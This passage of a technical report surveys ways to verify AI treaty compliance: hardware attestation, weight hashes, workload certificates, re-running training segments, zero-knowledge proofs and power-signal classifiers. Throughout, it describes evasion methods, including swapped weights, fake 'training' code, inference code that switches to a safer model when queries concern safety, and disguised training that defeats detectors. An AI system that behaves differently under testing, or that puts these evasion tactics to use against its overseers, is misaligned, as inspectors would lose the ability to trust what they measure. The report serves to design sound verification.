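The kernel module carries all commands and data to the GPU, and in confidential-computing mode it also handles the keys for its encrypted session with the GPU. A hostile version could leak those keys to the host, or replace an application's weights with a different set before they reach the GPU. In both cases the GPU would still produce valid reports, because its firmware would be unchanged.

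The user concluded that the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver, and named two Linux mechanisms that could do this. IMA hashes files as the system opens them and adds the hashes to a tamper-evident record, while dm-verity checks each block of a disk against hashes that the builder fixed in advance.

### From the CPU to the weight file

The evidence about the host starts with the confidential virtual machine (VM). On Intel processors with TDX, the CPU measures the VM's contents as the host creates it. According to *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large models, the CPU then produces a report containing this measurement, a measurement of Intel's TDX software, and a field that programs inside the VM can fill with data of their choice. Additional registers record the rest of the startup. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*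 (2026), these registers contain a hash of the whole boot chain, including the firmware and the kernel. If attestation fails, the VM does not launch and its disk stays encrypted.

The measurement must then extend to the driver and the application. One way to do this is to put everything into a single measured image. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, does this. The image contains a small program that runs first, applies a measured configuration file, fetches the attestation reports of attached devices such as GPUs, and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs. If the measurement is incomplete, an operator can change what runs without changing the measurement. For example, if it leaves out command-line arguments, an operator can start the approved program with an argument that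 points to a different weight file. The paper cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that gaps in measurement were a source of vulnerabilities.

Next, the inspector has to connect the virtual machine to a GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that appraises both in one request, for up to eight GPUs. Its software collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver, checks the CPU's part itself, and forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA. Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone, because a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE), meaning hardware that shields running code and data. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* links the two more tightly by placing the GPU's report in the user-data field of the CPU's report, so the CPU's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026),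 a design for running groups of such machines, also anchors trust in the CPU and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

A signature over both reports still does not prove that the virtual machine uses that particular GPU, so the measured driver has to ensure this. According to ACM Queue, the H100 and the driver inside the CPU's protected environment connect through a secure session under SPDM, the standard that also governs the GPU's report. If the driver sends weights only through a session with the GPU that signed the report, no other GPU can receive them. If a relay attack hides that this GPU is in another building, the model claim is still true, because the GPU runs the declared model.

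Finally, the measured program hashes the weights and puts the hash into the signed report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer. The system signs three statements: one for the model, one that fixes the private input before the computation begins, and one that ties the model, the input and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) to the output. Each statement includes a nonce from the verifier. The hash covers the base model and its adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. If it covered only the base model, an operator could add an undeclared adapter without changing the hash.

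Gloria Z warns that two very different models could get the same hash if the hashing scheme leaves the order of the values unclear or hashes too early in the loading process. For example, a scheme that hashes only the sequence of numbers, without the matrix's shape, gives the same hash for a 2 × 8 matrix and a 4 × 4 matrix that contain the same sixteen numbers in the same order. If the program hashes the file and then rounds the weights to a lower precision, the hash is of the original weights rather than the rounded ones sent to the GPU.

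| Evidence | What it establishes | What the inspector must assume |
|---|---|---|
| GPU report | A genuine GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware | NVIDIA guards its keys, and its firmware does what NVIDIA claims |
| Launch measurement of the confidential VM | The virtual machine started with known boot files | The CPU measures correctly and keeps the host out |
| Measured driver and application | Known programs handle the weights | The measurement includes every relevant setting, and nobody breaks into the kernel after startup |
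| Session with the attested GPU | The weights went to that GPU | The driver refuses other GPUs and keeps the session keys secret |
| Weight hash in the signed report | The program read weights with this hash | The program hashes everything it loads and uses the same weights for every answer |

If all the assumptions hold, the inspector can conclude that, after the nonce was sent, a known program in a confidential VM loaded weights with hash h onto GPU u and computed a particular output from a particular input. This conclusion covers the model claim for one job but not for other jobs on the same machine, because the host could start a second confidential VM with a different model.

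The inspector also has to know what the measured program does, which a hash does not reveal. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured image, ideally by rebuilding the image and getting the same hash. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still uncommon, and that AI companies' inference software is complex and often closed.

NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a design in which a broker releases the key to an encrypted model only after checking evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. This is of little help to an inspector, because a developer who trained the model already has an unencrypted copy and can run it without the broker.

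### Hashing a training run

To show how a model was trained, the measured program hashes the starting weights, the dataset, and the training code with its settings before the job begins. When the job ends, the program hashes the trained weights and signs all the hashes as one record. An inspector who trusts the program can conclude that running this code on this data turned the starting weights into the trained ones.

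Inspectors can link such records into a history. If a developer trained M in January and fine-tuned it in March, the starting hash in the March record should equal the final hash in the January record. A mismatch means somebody changed the weights in between, perhaps by training them at an undeclared site. A history that goes back to weights the program itself generated at random rules out earlier training. It would therefore also show whether the draft agreement's limit for new models or its lower limit for further training applies.

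Several prototypes keep records of this kind, and *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes two that rely on special hardware. AICert uses boot measurements from a separate security chip to bind together the training settings, dataset hashes and output weights, but it supports only fine-tuning inside one predefined software container. Atlas runs on Intel TDX and logs training and inference steps in a ledger that is meant to be unalterable.

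The AIBoMGen system works without a TEE. Developers upload a model, a dataset and training settings, but they cannot run their own code on the platform. The platform trains the model in a fixed workflow, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into the model. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature, or hash a file and compare it with the record. In tests on a computer with a consumer GPU, producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes, so the overhead for the longer job was under 0.2%.

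These were small jobs, and hashing time grows with the amount of data. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 700 gigabytes of weights would take about twelve minutes, which is still negligible next to a training run of several months.

AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow. Its records are also only as trustworthy as the platform's operator, who holds the signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, and that a TEE could later support a wider range of user code. Under a treaty, the prover could not operate the platform, and few developers would hand their training runs to a platform that a rival state controls.

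### Workload certificates

Frontier developers write their own training code and change it often, so a fixed list of approved workflows would not suit them. Baker and colleagues propose moving the record-keeping into the system software underneath the developer's code. The chips and CPUs would use tamper-evident secure boot to ensure that this software is always present. The software would then issue a workload certificate for each job in three steps.

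1. The prover declares the job. When loading it, the prover states whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The prover does not declare the code separately, since the system software can see what it loads.
2. The system software checks the declaration by analysing the code, the data in memory while the job runs, or both. For example, trained weights should take part in the operations by which chips combine their updates, and they should be the main output of the cluster when training ends.
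3. The system software checks whether the model, data and code have the properties that the rules require, for example by running a safety evaluation on the model.

A separate step deals with certificates that a prover might delete or never produce, which concerns completeness.

The check in step 2 is necessary because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a prover could encode the weights of a forbidden model in an output that looks harmless. A cluster can also generate its own training data, so a record of the files that enter it may miss some of the data. The system software therefore has to inspect the job itself.

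The system software can run the checks on the cluster itself, or the verifier can run them in a confidential environment that returns only a few bits, which protects both sides' secrets. The system software can also sign a log of the data for later testing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a version of this last option in which the prover's hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short fingerprints that identify data without revealing it. Later, in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, the prover supplies the data and the verifier checks that it matches the fingerprints before testing it. Harack also gives a reason to keep the verifier's tests secret, since a prover who knows them can produce computations that pass the tests but defeat their purpose.

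In a large training run, a cluster may also mix compliant chips with chips that lack the certificate software. The noncompliant chips could exchange data without logging it, or a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips request proof from each other that they run the protocol, or that the main CPU list every chip in the certificate, so that an inspector can notice additions and omissions.

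Nobody appears to have built the full protocol. Baker and colleagues list several open research problems, including how to check the locations of code and data when a prover may have disguised them. The system software must also resist attacks by the jobs it supervises. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in Linux in recent years, although people have scrutinized its code for decades. But an operating system that only has to run AI workloads could be much smaller, and some open-source hypervisors have tens of thousands of lines of exposed code instead of millions.

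### A hash identifies a file

Even a perfect certificate identifies a model only by its exact weights, and a change too small to affect the model's behaviour still gives it a new hash. A treaty therefore could not ban models by listing their hashes, because a prover could make such a change in seconds. A list of approved hashes works better, since a changed model would no longer match it.

An approved list also excludes harmlessly modified models, so each copy rounded to a lower precision would need its own approval. Workload certificates could reduce this burden. If a certificate shows that a known rounding program turned approved model M into M′, and the parties agree that rounding is harmless, the inspector can add M′ to the list without testing it from scratch. This would not work for fine-tuning, which may remove safeguards.

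The inspector also can't tell from a hash what a model can do, and has to run tests and attach the results to the hash, as in step 3 of the protocol. The results may not hold when the same weights run with a different system prompt or additional tools, so the certificate should cover the surrounding software too.

### When the declared weights are not the ones in use

A more serious objection is that a job can load the declared weights, hash them correctly and then use others. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that never trains. It copies finished weights, which the prover has hidden in the training data, over the old ones. The input and output hashes are all correct, so the certificate records a training run that never took place. For inference, they describe code that switches to a safer model whenever a query concerns safety. An inspector who tests the system with dangerous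 questions would then get answers from the safer model, while ordinary users would get the other one.

One safeguard is to inspect the code. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to have the standard structure of gradient descent, the method of improving a model by many small corrections. Code that copies weights out of a dataset would not fit this structure. AI models could also search code for suspicious features. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves in certain ways, would give stronger assurance but could force developers into strict formats and slow their work. To check the data, an inspector could test whether its statistics match ordinary text, or ask the prover to show where a random sample came from.

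These methods are imperfect, and detecting hidden behaviour in arbitrary software is notoriously hard. Baker and colleagues argue that the inspector's task is easier than a general search for backdoors, which has to rule out triggers that nobody has used yet. The inspector only needs to know whether hidden code had much effect on the inputs the job actually received. The parties could also store programs securely for later examination. A prover who expected better detection tools in five years might then hesitate to cheat today, at least over a long period.

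The inspector could also test whether the declared weights are in the GPU's memory. Gloria Z describes a challenge in which the GPU must quickly compute something that depends on the weights. If they are stored elsewhere, fetching them makes the answer late. But a GPU with spare memory could hold both the declared model and another one, so the challenge cannot show which of them served users.

### Re-running part of the work

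A verifier can also test a declaration by repeating some of the computation and comparing the results. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at intervals during training). The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and re-trains from one to the next. If the result is close to the saved checkpoint, that segment of the training history is plausible.

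Shavit applied the approach to arms control in 2023. In his proposal, firmware on the chips occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the developer keeps a training transcript detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights. Inspectors can ask for a transcript that explains each snapshot. The snapshots connect the declared training to the weights that were on the chip, which a transcript alone does not do.

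Later work concentrated on faked training histories. A prover might construct checkpoints that pass the test without having done the training, or join segments of different runs into one. A random sample would probably miss the join because it is visible at only one point in the history. In 2023, Choi and colleagues therefore distinguished between faithfulness, which means that the declared run reproduces the claimed results, and uniqueness, which means that a prover could not in practice have made the declaration without doing the run. Re-running segments tests faithfulness. For uniqueness, they proposed that the initial weights and the order of the data should be random in a way the verifier can confirm. They also check that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it saw most recently, which takes little enough compute that the verifier can check every segment.

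Random ordering defeats any attack that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of data. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that experiments so far have been limited and that no theory rules out new attacks. Random ordering is also incompatible with training in which the model generates its own data as it goes, as in much of today's reinforcement learning. The verifier would then have to check how the data was generated.

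The most detailed recent prototype is AFTUNE, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026). It addresses the commercial problem of a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model but cannot see the weights. Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to train a large model entirely inside a TEE, so AFTUNE trains normally on GPUs and uses a TEE on the CPU only for checking.

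AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few training steps. While the model trains, the provider stores the values that enter and leave each block, such as the weights at its first and last step and the signals passing between layers, and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. For each chosen block, the TEE loads the stored values, checks them against the hashes, repeats the computation and confirms that the result matches the stored one within a small tolerance. The output of one block is the input of the next, so correctly computed blocks fit together into a complete run.

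Recording added 11% to 28% to training time for Qwen3-14B, depending on block size, and 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the largest blocks, Qwen3-14B produced 179 gigabytes of records for 2,048 training samples, so a million samples of the same length would need about 87 terabytes. Larger blocks save time and space during training but take longer to check, up to 122 seconds per block for Qwen3-14B.

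Suppose a provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks. If the customer checks ten blocks at random, the chance that none of the ten was tampered with is about 0.9^10, or 35%, so the customer detects the tampering about 65% of the time. Tampering is much easier to catch when it affects many blocks. For Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5% of blocks gave an 87% chance of detecting a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. When a provider altered only a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half of all blocks detected it only 50% of the time.

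GPUs and CPUs round numbers slightly differently, so an honest result never matches exactly, and an attacker could exploit the tolerance this requires. In tests of inference with bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the rounding differences were often as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking inference, although they add that an attacker would rarely have time to compute such changes while a user waits. For training, 16-bit numbers were sufficient, because harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding differences. Baker and colleagues instead suggest removing the hardware's randomness, which they believe operators can do for inference with little overhead.

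An inspector could not use AFTUNE unchanged. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the customer supplies the training data and settings and knows the hash of the base model, so a deviation is easy to define. Under a treaty, the prover supplies all of these and may declare a run full of hidden tricks, and the TEE would faithfully reproduce them. Re-running the work must therefore be combined with the code and data checks. An inspector would also depend on the TEE and on access to the prover's stored records. The experiments only cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a frontier run is far larger and uses many more machines.

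### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a prover can convince others that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs or relying on trusted chips. For AI, the prover first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, then translates the computation into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds without a vendor's key. This would suit a treaty, because the parties might not trust each other's hardware.

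Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the published systems. Proving that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens (roughly, word fragments) took over 13 minutes on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The training systems it covers mainly prove low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small adapter and leaves the base model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took between 122 and 249 seconds, around a thousand times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, a fine-tuning job of 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove, compared with about 40 minutes to run.

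The main reason is the volume of intermediate values. A proof has to account for every one, and it represents them as whole numbers much wider than the 8-bit and 16-bit formats AI chips are built for. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processed one layer at a time.

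The computation needed for proofs may be falling. Xia and colleagues include a company's claim that it proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. If the claim is correct, verifiable inference would be practical for some services today. But it comes from a blog post without peer review, and it concerns inference, not training. Systems that prove something narrower than every training step can also need less computation. One proves that a finished checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for one 512-token input. This would show an inspector how well the model performs but not how the developer trained it.

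| Method | What the inspector relies on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash from a confidential VM | CPU and GPU vendors, the measured program | One hash at startup, plus the cost of confidential-computing mode |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, for small models |
| AFTUNE | The CPU vendor, hidden random sampling, the prover's stored records | 11% to 36% more training time at 8 and 14 billion parameters, plus storage and checking |
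| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Cryptography, a correct translation into equations | About 1,000 times the duration of each step |

A zero-knowledge proof does not settle which model ran either. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured round the model to integers or a similar format, and the proof covers only the rounded version. If an operator serves the original weights to users, the proof is about a slightly different model. The parties would have to decide whether the two count as the same, or the operator would have to serve the rounded version.

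## Showing whether a job was training or inference

An inspector who knows which model a GPU loaded still does not know what the job did with it. A company could load an approved model, serve customers with it during the day and train it further at night. Claiming that a job was inference means claiming that it left the weights of every model unchanged, and a GPU's attestation report contains no evidence about whether it did.

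### Why the firmware is the same for both

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the input runs through the model's layers to produce an output. Serving systems divide it into prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, which generates the answer one token at a time. Training starts with the same forward pass. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which describes how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer uses it to update the weights.

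A GPU uses the same kinds of arithmetic for training and inference. The host sends it small programs called kernels, and the firmware schedules whatever arrives. The attestation report's hashes do not cover the kernels, so the hashes stay the same when an operator switches from inference to training.

Chips that could only do inference would change this, because the hardware model in today's reports would then support the claim that a job was inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes such chips among the technologies whose development would have to start early.

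### Jobs that are hard to label

The test in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is whether any parameters changed. Several common jobs fit it badly.

- **Fine-tuning** changes weights, so it is training, however small the job. That includes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only an adapter. The draft allows some further training of existing models, so a correct "training" label does not prove a violation.
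- **Reinforcement learning** alternates between generating answers and updating the weights according to how good the answers were. If an operator runs the two halves as separate jobs, an inspector can only classify the generating half by finding out where the answers went.
- **Synthetic data generation** uses one model to write text on which another will train, perhaps months later. By the parameter test this is inference. The parties would have to decide whether its compute counts towards the second model's total.
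- **Scientific computing**, such as climate simulation, is neither training nor inference, but it can keep thousands of GPUs busy for weeks. Ansari notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish it from AI training.

Some jobs calculate gradients and then discard them, for example to study a model. They change no weights but do nearly all the computation of training.

### Inspecting the job from inside

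Software on the host could examine the program, the memory that the program rewrites, and the data that chips exchange.

The simplest case is a program that cannot train. Suppose a provider puts an inference server into a measured confidential VM. The server loads weights, accepts text and returns text. It contains no backward pass or optimizer and never runs code supplied by users. An inspector who has read the source code and matched the launch measurement can conclude that the VM trained nothing, if nobody broke into it after startup. This conclusion needs only the chain of CPU and GPU evidence that also supports the model claim. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the protections on existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

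A fixed server would suit companies that serve finished models, but not research clusters, where people write new code every day and the measured image is a general programming environment. On those clusters, the system software proposed for workload certificates would have to check each program as it loads. It could look for the standard routines that produce a backward pass, but a developer could avoid them by writing the same arithmetic as ordinary matrix multiplications.

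Memory gives a second kind of evidence. During training, the optimizer rewrites the weights at every step. During inference, the weights stay fixed while the job rewrites its working data, such as the stored context of each conversation. On today's hardware, a measured program could already hash the weights before and after a job. Matching hashes would show that this copy of the model did not change, but the job could have trained a second copy elsewhere in memory. To rule that out, the monitoring software would have to account for everything the job wrote. LoRA makes this harder because an adapter is small enough to be mistaken for working data.

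The host's driver cannot easily do this accounting, because kernels write to the GPU's memory directly. Scher and Thiergart describe a hardware alternative called FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor next to the AI chip that can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. In 2024 they thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari points out that published research does not yet cover how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the processor.

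The third kind of evidence is communication between GPUs. When many GPUs train one model together, they have to combine their gradients, usually at every step. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that this exchange takes place on the cluster's internal network, so an inspector cannot observe it from outside the site. Measured system software could record the exchange, but someone would have to write that software.

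An agreement could instead limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. As a rough illustration, a group that generates 250,000 tokens per second, at four bytes each, sends out one megabyte per second, well under a limit of ten megabytes per second. The gradient of a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Sending it through the same connection would take almost four hours, and a training run needs many thousands of steps.

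Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, but no access to the developer's code. The limit does not stop training inside a group, however. At full rated speed, 128 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP (the draft agreement's Monitored Threshold) in 22 hours and 10^24 FLOP (its Strict Threshold) in about three months. The limit would also let through the short texts that reinforcement learning produces, and training methods that exchange gradients less often would weaken it further.

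### Reading signals from outside

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. Here, the examples are recordings of power, current or other physical signals, and the categories are usually training, inference and non-AI work. The verifier does not need to see any code, weights or data.

Policy papers often cite an accuracy of 95% as evidence that training can be told apart from inference. The figure comes from recordings of jobs on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published 3,430 labelled jobs and asked others to identify the type of neural network from about 60 seconds of GPU readings. The paper's own best attempt reached 93%, and *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) reports more than 95%.

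All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the experiment never tested whether a classifier could separate training from inference. It also didn't test jobs that someone was trying to disguise. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a policy paper, describes the result fairly accurately as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Ansari later describes it as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which the data do not support.

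Four studies address whether a job was training or inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the GPU's built-in sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole site. The most recent, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026), also used a current probe but fitted its detector only to permitted work.

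| Study | Signal | Operator does not hide training | Operator hides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine sensor readings per second from the GPU, nine GPU models | 98.2% of windows correctly labelled | 92.2% detected on average with methods new to the classifier; 43% and 87% for two methods designed with knowledge of it |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one H200 | 97% of five-second recordings correctly labelled | At least 99% detected for three methods; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
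| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day for the most effective method, with 0.1% false alarms per run |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one H200 | All training windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected, by a detector that had never seen training |

#### Sensors on the chip

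Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 sensor recordings, 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work. The sensors measure quantities such as power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host. Performance counters give more detail, but reading them with NVIDIA's profiling tool slows a job by a factor of at least 13.

On an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so a snapshot of GPU activity would not be enough to identify training. The classifier therefore also uses patterns over time, such as regular rises and falls in power.

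Rahman and Tajdari then went through five rounds of inventing ways to disguise training and refitting the classifier to catch them. At first, one disguise reduced detection to zero. Once the classifier had examples of a method, it caught that method every time, but it has difficulty with methods it has not seen. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked, and the hardest method to detect combined LoRA with a large amount of real inference.

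One argument for using energy consumption to distinguish training from inference is that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. But a verifier who does not know how much text the job processed cannot apply this ratio, since a long inference job can use as much energy as a short training job.

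A bigger problem for a treaty is that the operator's software reads the sensors and could replace the numbers. Rahman and Tajdari write that preventing this would require a protected way of reading the sensors, signed readings that the operator cannot replay, and attestation of the monitoring program. A measured confidential VM could provide that attestation today, but the other two would need new firmware because NVIDIA's attestation result contains no sensor readings.

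#### A probe on the power cable

A verifier's own probe avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing both inference and training on the same H200, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The optimizer update was the easiest part of training to recognise. Memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does, so the GPU briefly draws less current, in a distinctive pattern.

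The fourth evasion method in the table hides brief LoRA updates among long stretches of inference. The update took up only about 1% of a recording, too little to change the averages the classifier used. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip raised detection to at least 98%. Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69%.

The experiment's inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the generation of answers, which is an important gap. When Kimpson applied the two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to his own recordings of a different model, one labelled all of the permitted prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. His equipment and recordings differed from theirs, so this is not a fair ranking of the detectors, but it suggests that a verifier can't assume a classifier developed in one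 laboratory will work at another site.

#### Comparing with declared work

Kimpson fits the detector to the operator's declared work and flags everything else. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that temporary access to an operator's code might make classification feasible, because it would supply correctly labelled examples from the site. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current while one H200 ran a model with 168 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. The declared work was generating answers, processing prompts and idling.

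The detector also ran continuously over a full day of recordings with 188 short episodes of training hidden in permitted inference. It detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the true rate during serving could be as high as about six false alarms per hour. The operator in these tests did not adapt the disguise to the detector, and the tests did not include the LoRA method that had been hardest for the earlier classifiers.

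The reference recording is the weak point. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors are recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal, and no alarm will reveal the mistake. Accidentally leaving a kind of work out of the data used to fit the detector can have the same effect if that work is still used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly run known training jobs as a test. The test jobs have to closely resemble the declared work, because in one case the monitor still caught undisguised training but missed disguised training.

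An alarm from this detector indicates only that the work was undeclared. The detector raised an alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged training that discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

#### A meter for the whole site

For a site with thousands of GPUs, one power meter would be much more convenient than thousands of probes. *How to Catch a GPU* is pessimistic about this because a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, like many other industrial users, so the size of the load does not identify it as AI. Kimpson and colleagues look instead at rapid changes in the load. In a large training run, all the GPUs together calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once per second, so the power draw of the whole site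 pulses. Inference has no comparable rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The pulse speeds up and slows down as hardware overheats or networks become congested, so a test for a fixed frequency soon fails. Their detector tracks the frequency as it changes. The meter must take at least two readings per second and average over no more than half a second. When it averaged over one second, detection fell to 32%.

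Of eight ways to hide the pulse, only large variations in the amount of work per step defeated the detector in most five-minute windows. The most effective version hid the pulse in 73% of windows, but the detector still caught about seven in eight runs within a day. It would probably never have caught the rest. In a small training experiment, this version needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

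All of the power data in this study are simulated, and the researchers' own model of inference power has not been checked against real measurements. The study also did not simulate an operator with batteries large enough to flatten the load. Operators may install such batteries for the ordinary purpose of protecting the power grid, and the verifier would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

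### False alarms in 10,000 jobs

Accuracy figures such as 98% can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 inference jobs, and ten of them are secretly training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If these rates applied to whole jobs, the verifier would get about 316 alarms, of which only about ten, or 3%, would be real. If the operator used the method with 43% detection, about four of 310 alarms would be real, and six training jobs would go unnoticed.

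The error rates seem to apply to 30-second windows. An hour-long job has 120 of them, and if the errors were independent, about 98% of honest jobs would have at least one false alarm. A verifier therefore needs a rule for combining windows. Kimpson's method, for example, raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows are suspicious.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per job would cut the verifier's false alarms from 306 to ten. Kimpson and colleagues aimed for 0.1% per site per day, rather than per job. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, they got three false alarms, or 0.15%.

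The verifier could start with the easiest checks. If a flagged job ran in an approved inference-only image, the alarm is probably false. For the others, the verifier could compare the alarm with the operator's declaration, since permitted fine-tuning, large batches of model evaluations and servers that only process prompts can all resemble a forbidden training run. The remaining jobs would need closer inspection, such as checking which chips exchanged data or re-running part of the job in a secure facility. If each of the 316 alarms took half a day, checking them all would take 158 working days.

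A second detector with the same error rate could reduce the 306 false alarms to about nine, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. Two detectors that both confuse prompt processing with training would mostly flag the same honest jobs. Combining an outside signal with evidence from measured software is more promising, because the two are likely to fail for different reasons.

Some flagged jobs will turn out to be training that the agreement permits, and the verifier then has to find out how large they were. The pulse in a site's power doesn't show their size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses size by using power measurements to set an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place.

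## Showing how much training compute was used

A verifier can put a rough upper limit on the compute used in a training run without measuring it directly, because every GPU has a maximum speed. Multiplying the number of GPUs by that speed and by how long the operator had them gives the most arithmetic the GPUs could have done. Attestation reports already contain a unique identifier for each GPU, which lets the verifier count them, and the hardware model, which determines the speed.

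### A ceiling from the inventory

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, and each one returns a valid report with a different identifier. The H100's rated speed is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 30 days contain about 2.59 million seconds. The ceiling for the month is therefore

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (2.59 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training runs fall well short of the rated speed because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the rated speed, these GPUs would do about 10^25 FLOP in the month, which is the EU's threshold. But if they had been idle for all 30 days, their reports would have been just as valid, with the same hashes and settings. The reports are therefore consistent with any total for the month from zero to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

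The ceiling also depends on the number format. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the H100's speed at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit integers, twice the 16-bit rate. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts the raw number of operations whenever that is higher than the 16-bit equivalent, so under its rules the ceiling would be 5.1 × 10^25 operations.

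For a small fleet, the ceiling can be all the verifier needs. A hundred H100s running at full speed for a year could do 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format, or 6.2 × 10^24 in 8-bit. Both are under the EU's threshold of 10^25, so if an agreement used that threshold, a verifier who was sure of the inventory would not need to know what those GPUs did that year. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 is too low for this to work, since the same GPUs could reach it in 58 days in 8-bit format.

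A model may also have been trained partly on GPUs at other sites. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres with few AI chips, but point out that several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could train one model together. They add that a state secretly breaking an agreement might well do this. The verifier therefore has to add up the ceilings of all sites that could have cooperated. Four sites with a hundred H100s each could together exceed 10^25 FLOP in a year.

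### Deducting work that the verifier can confirm

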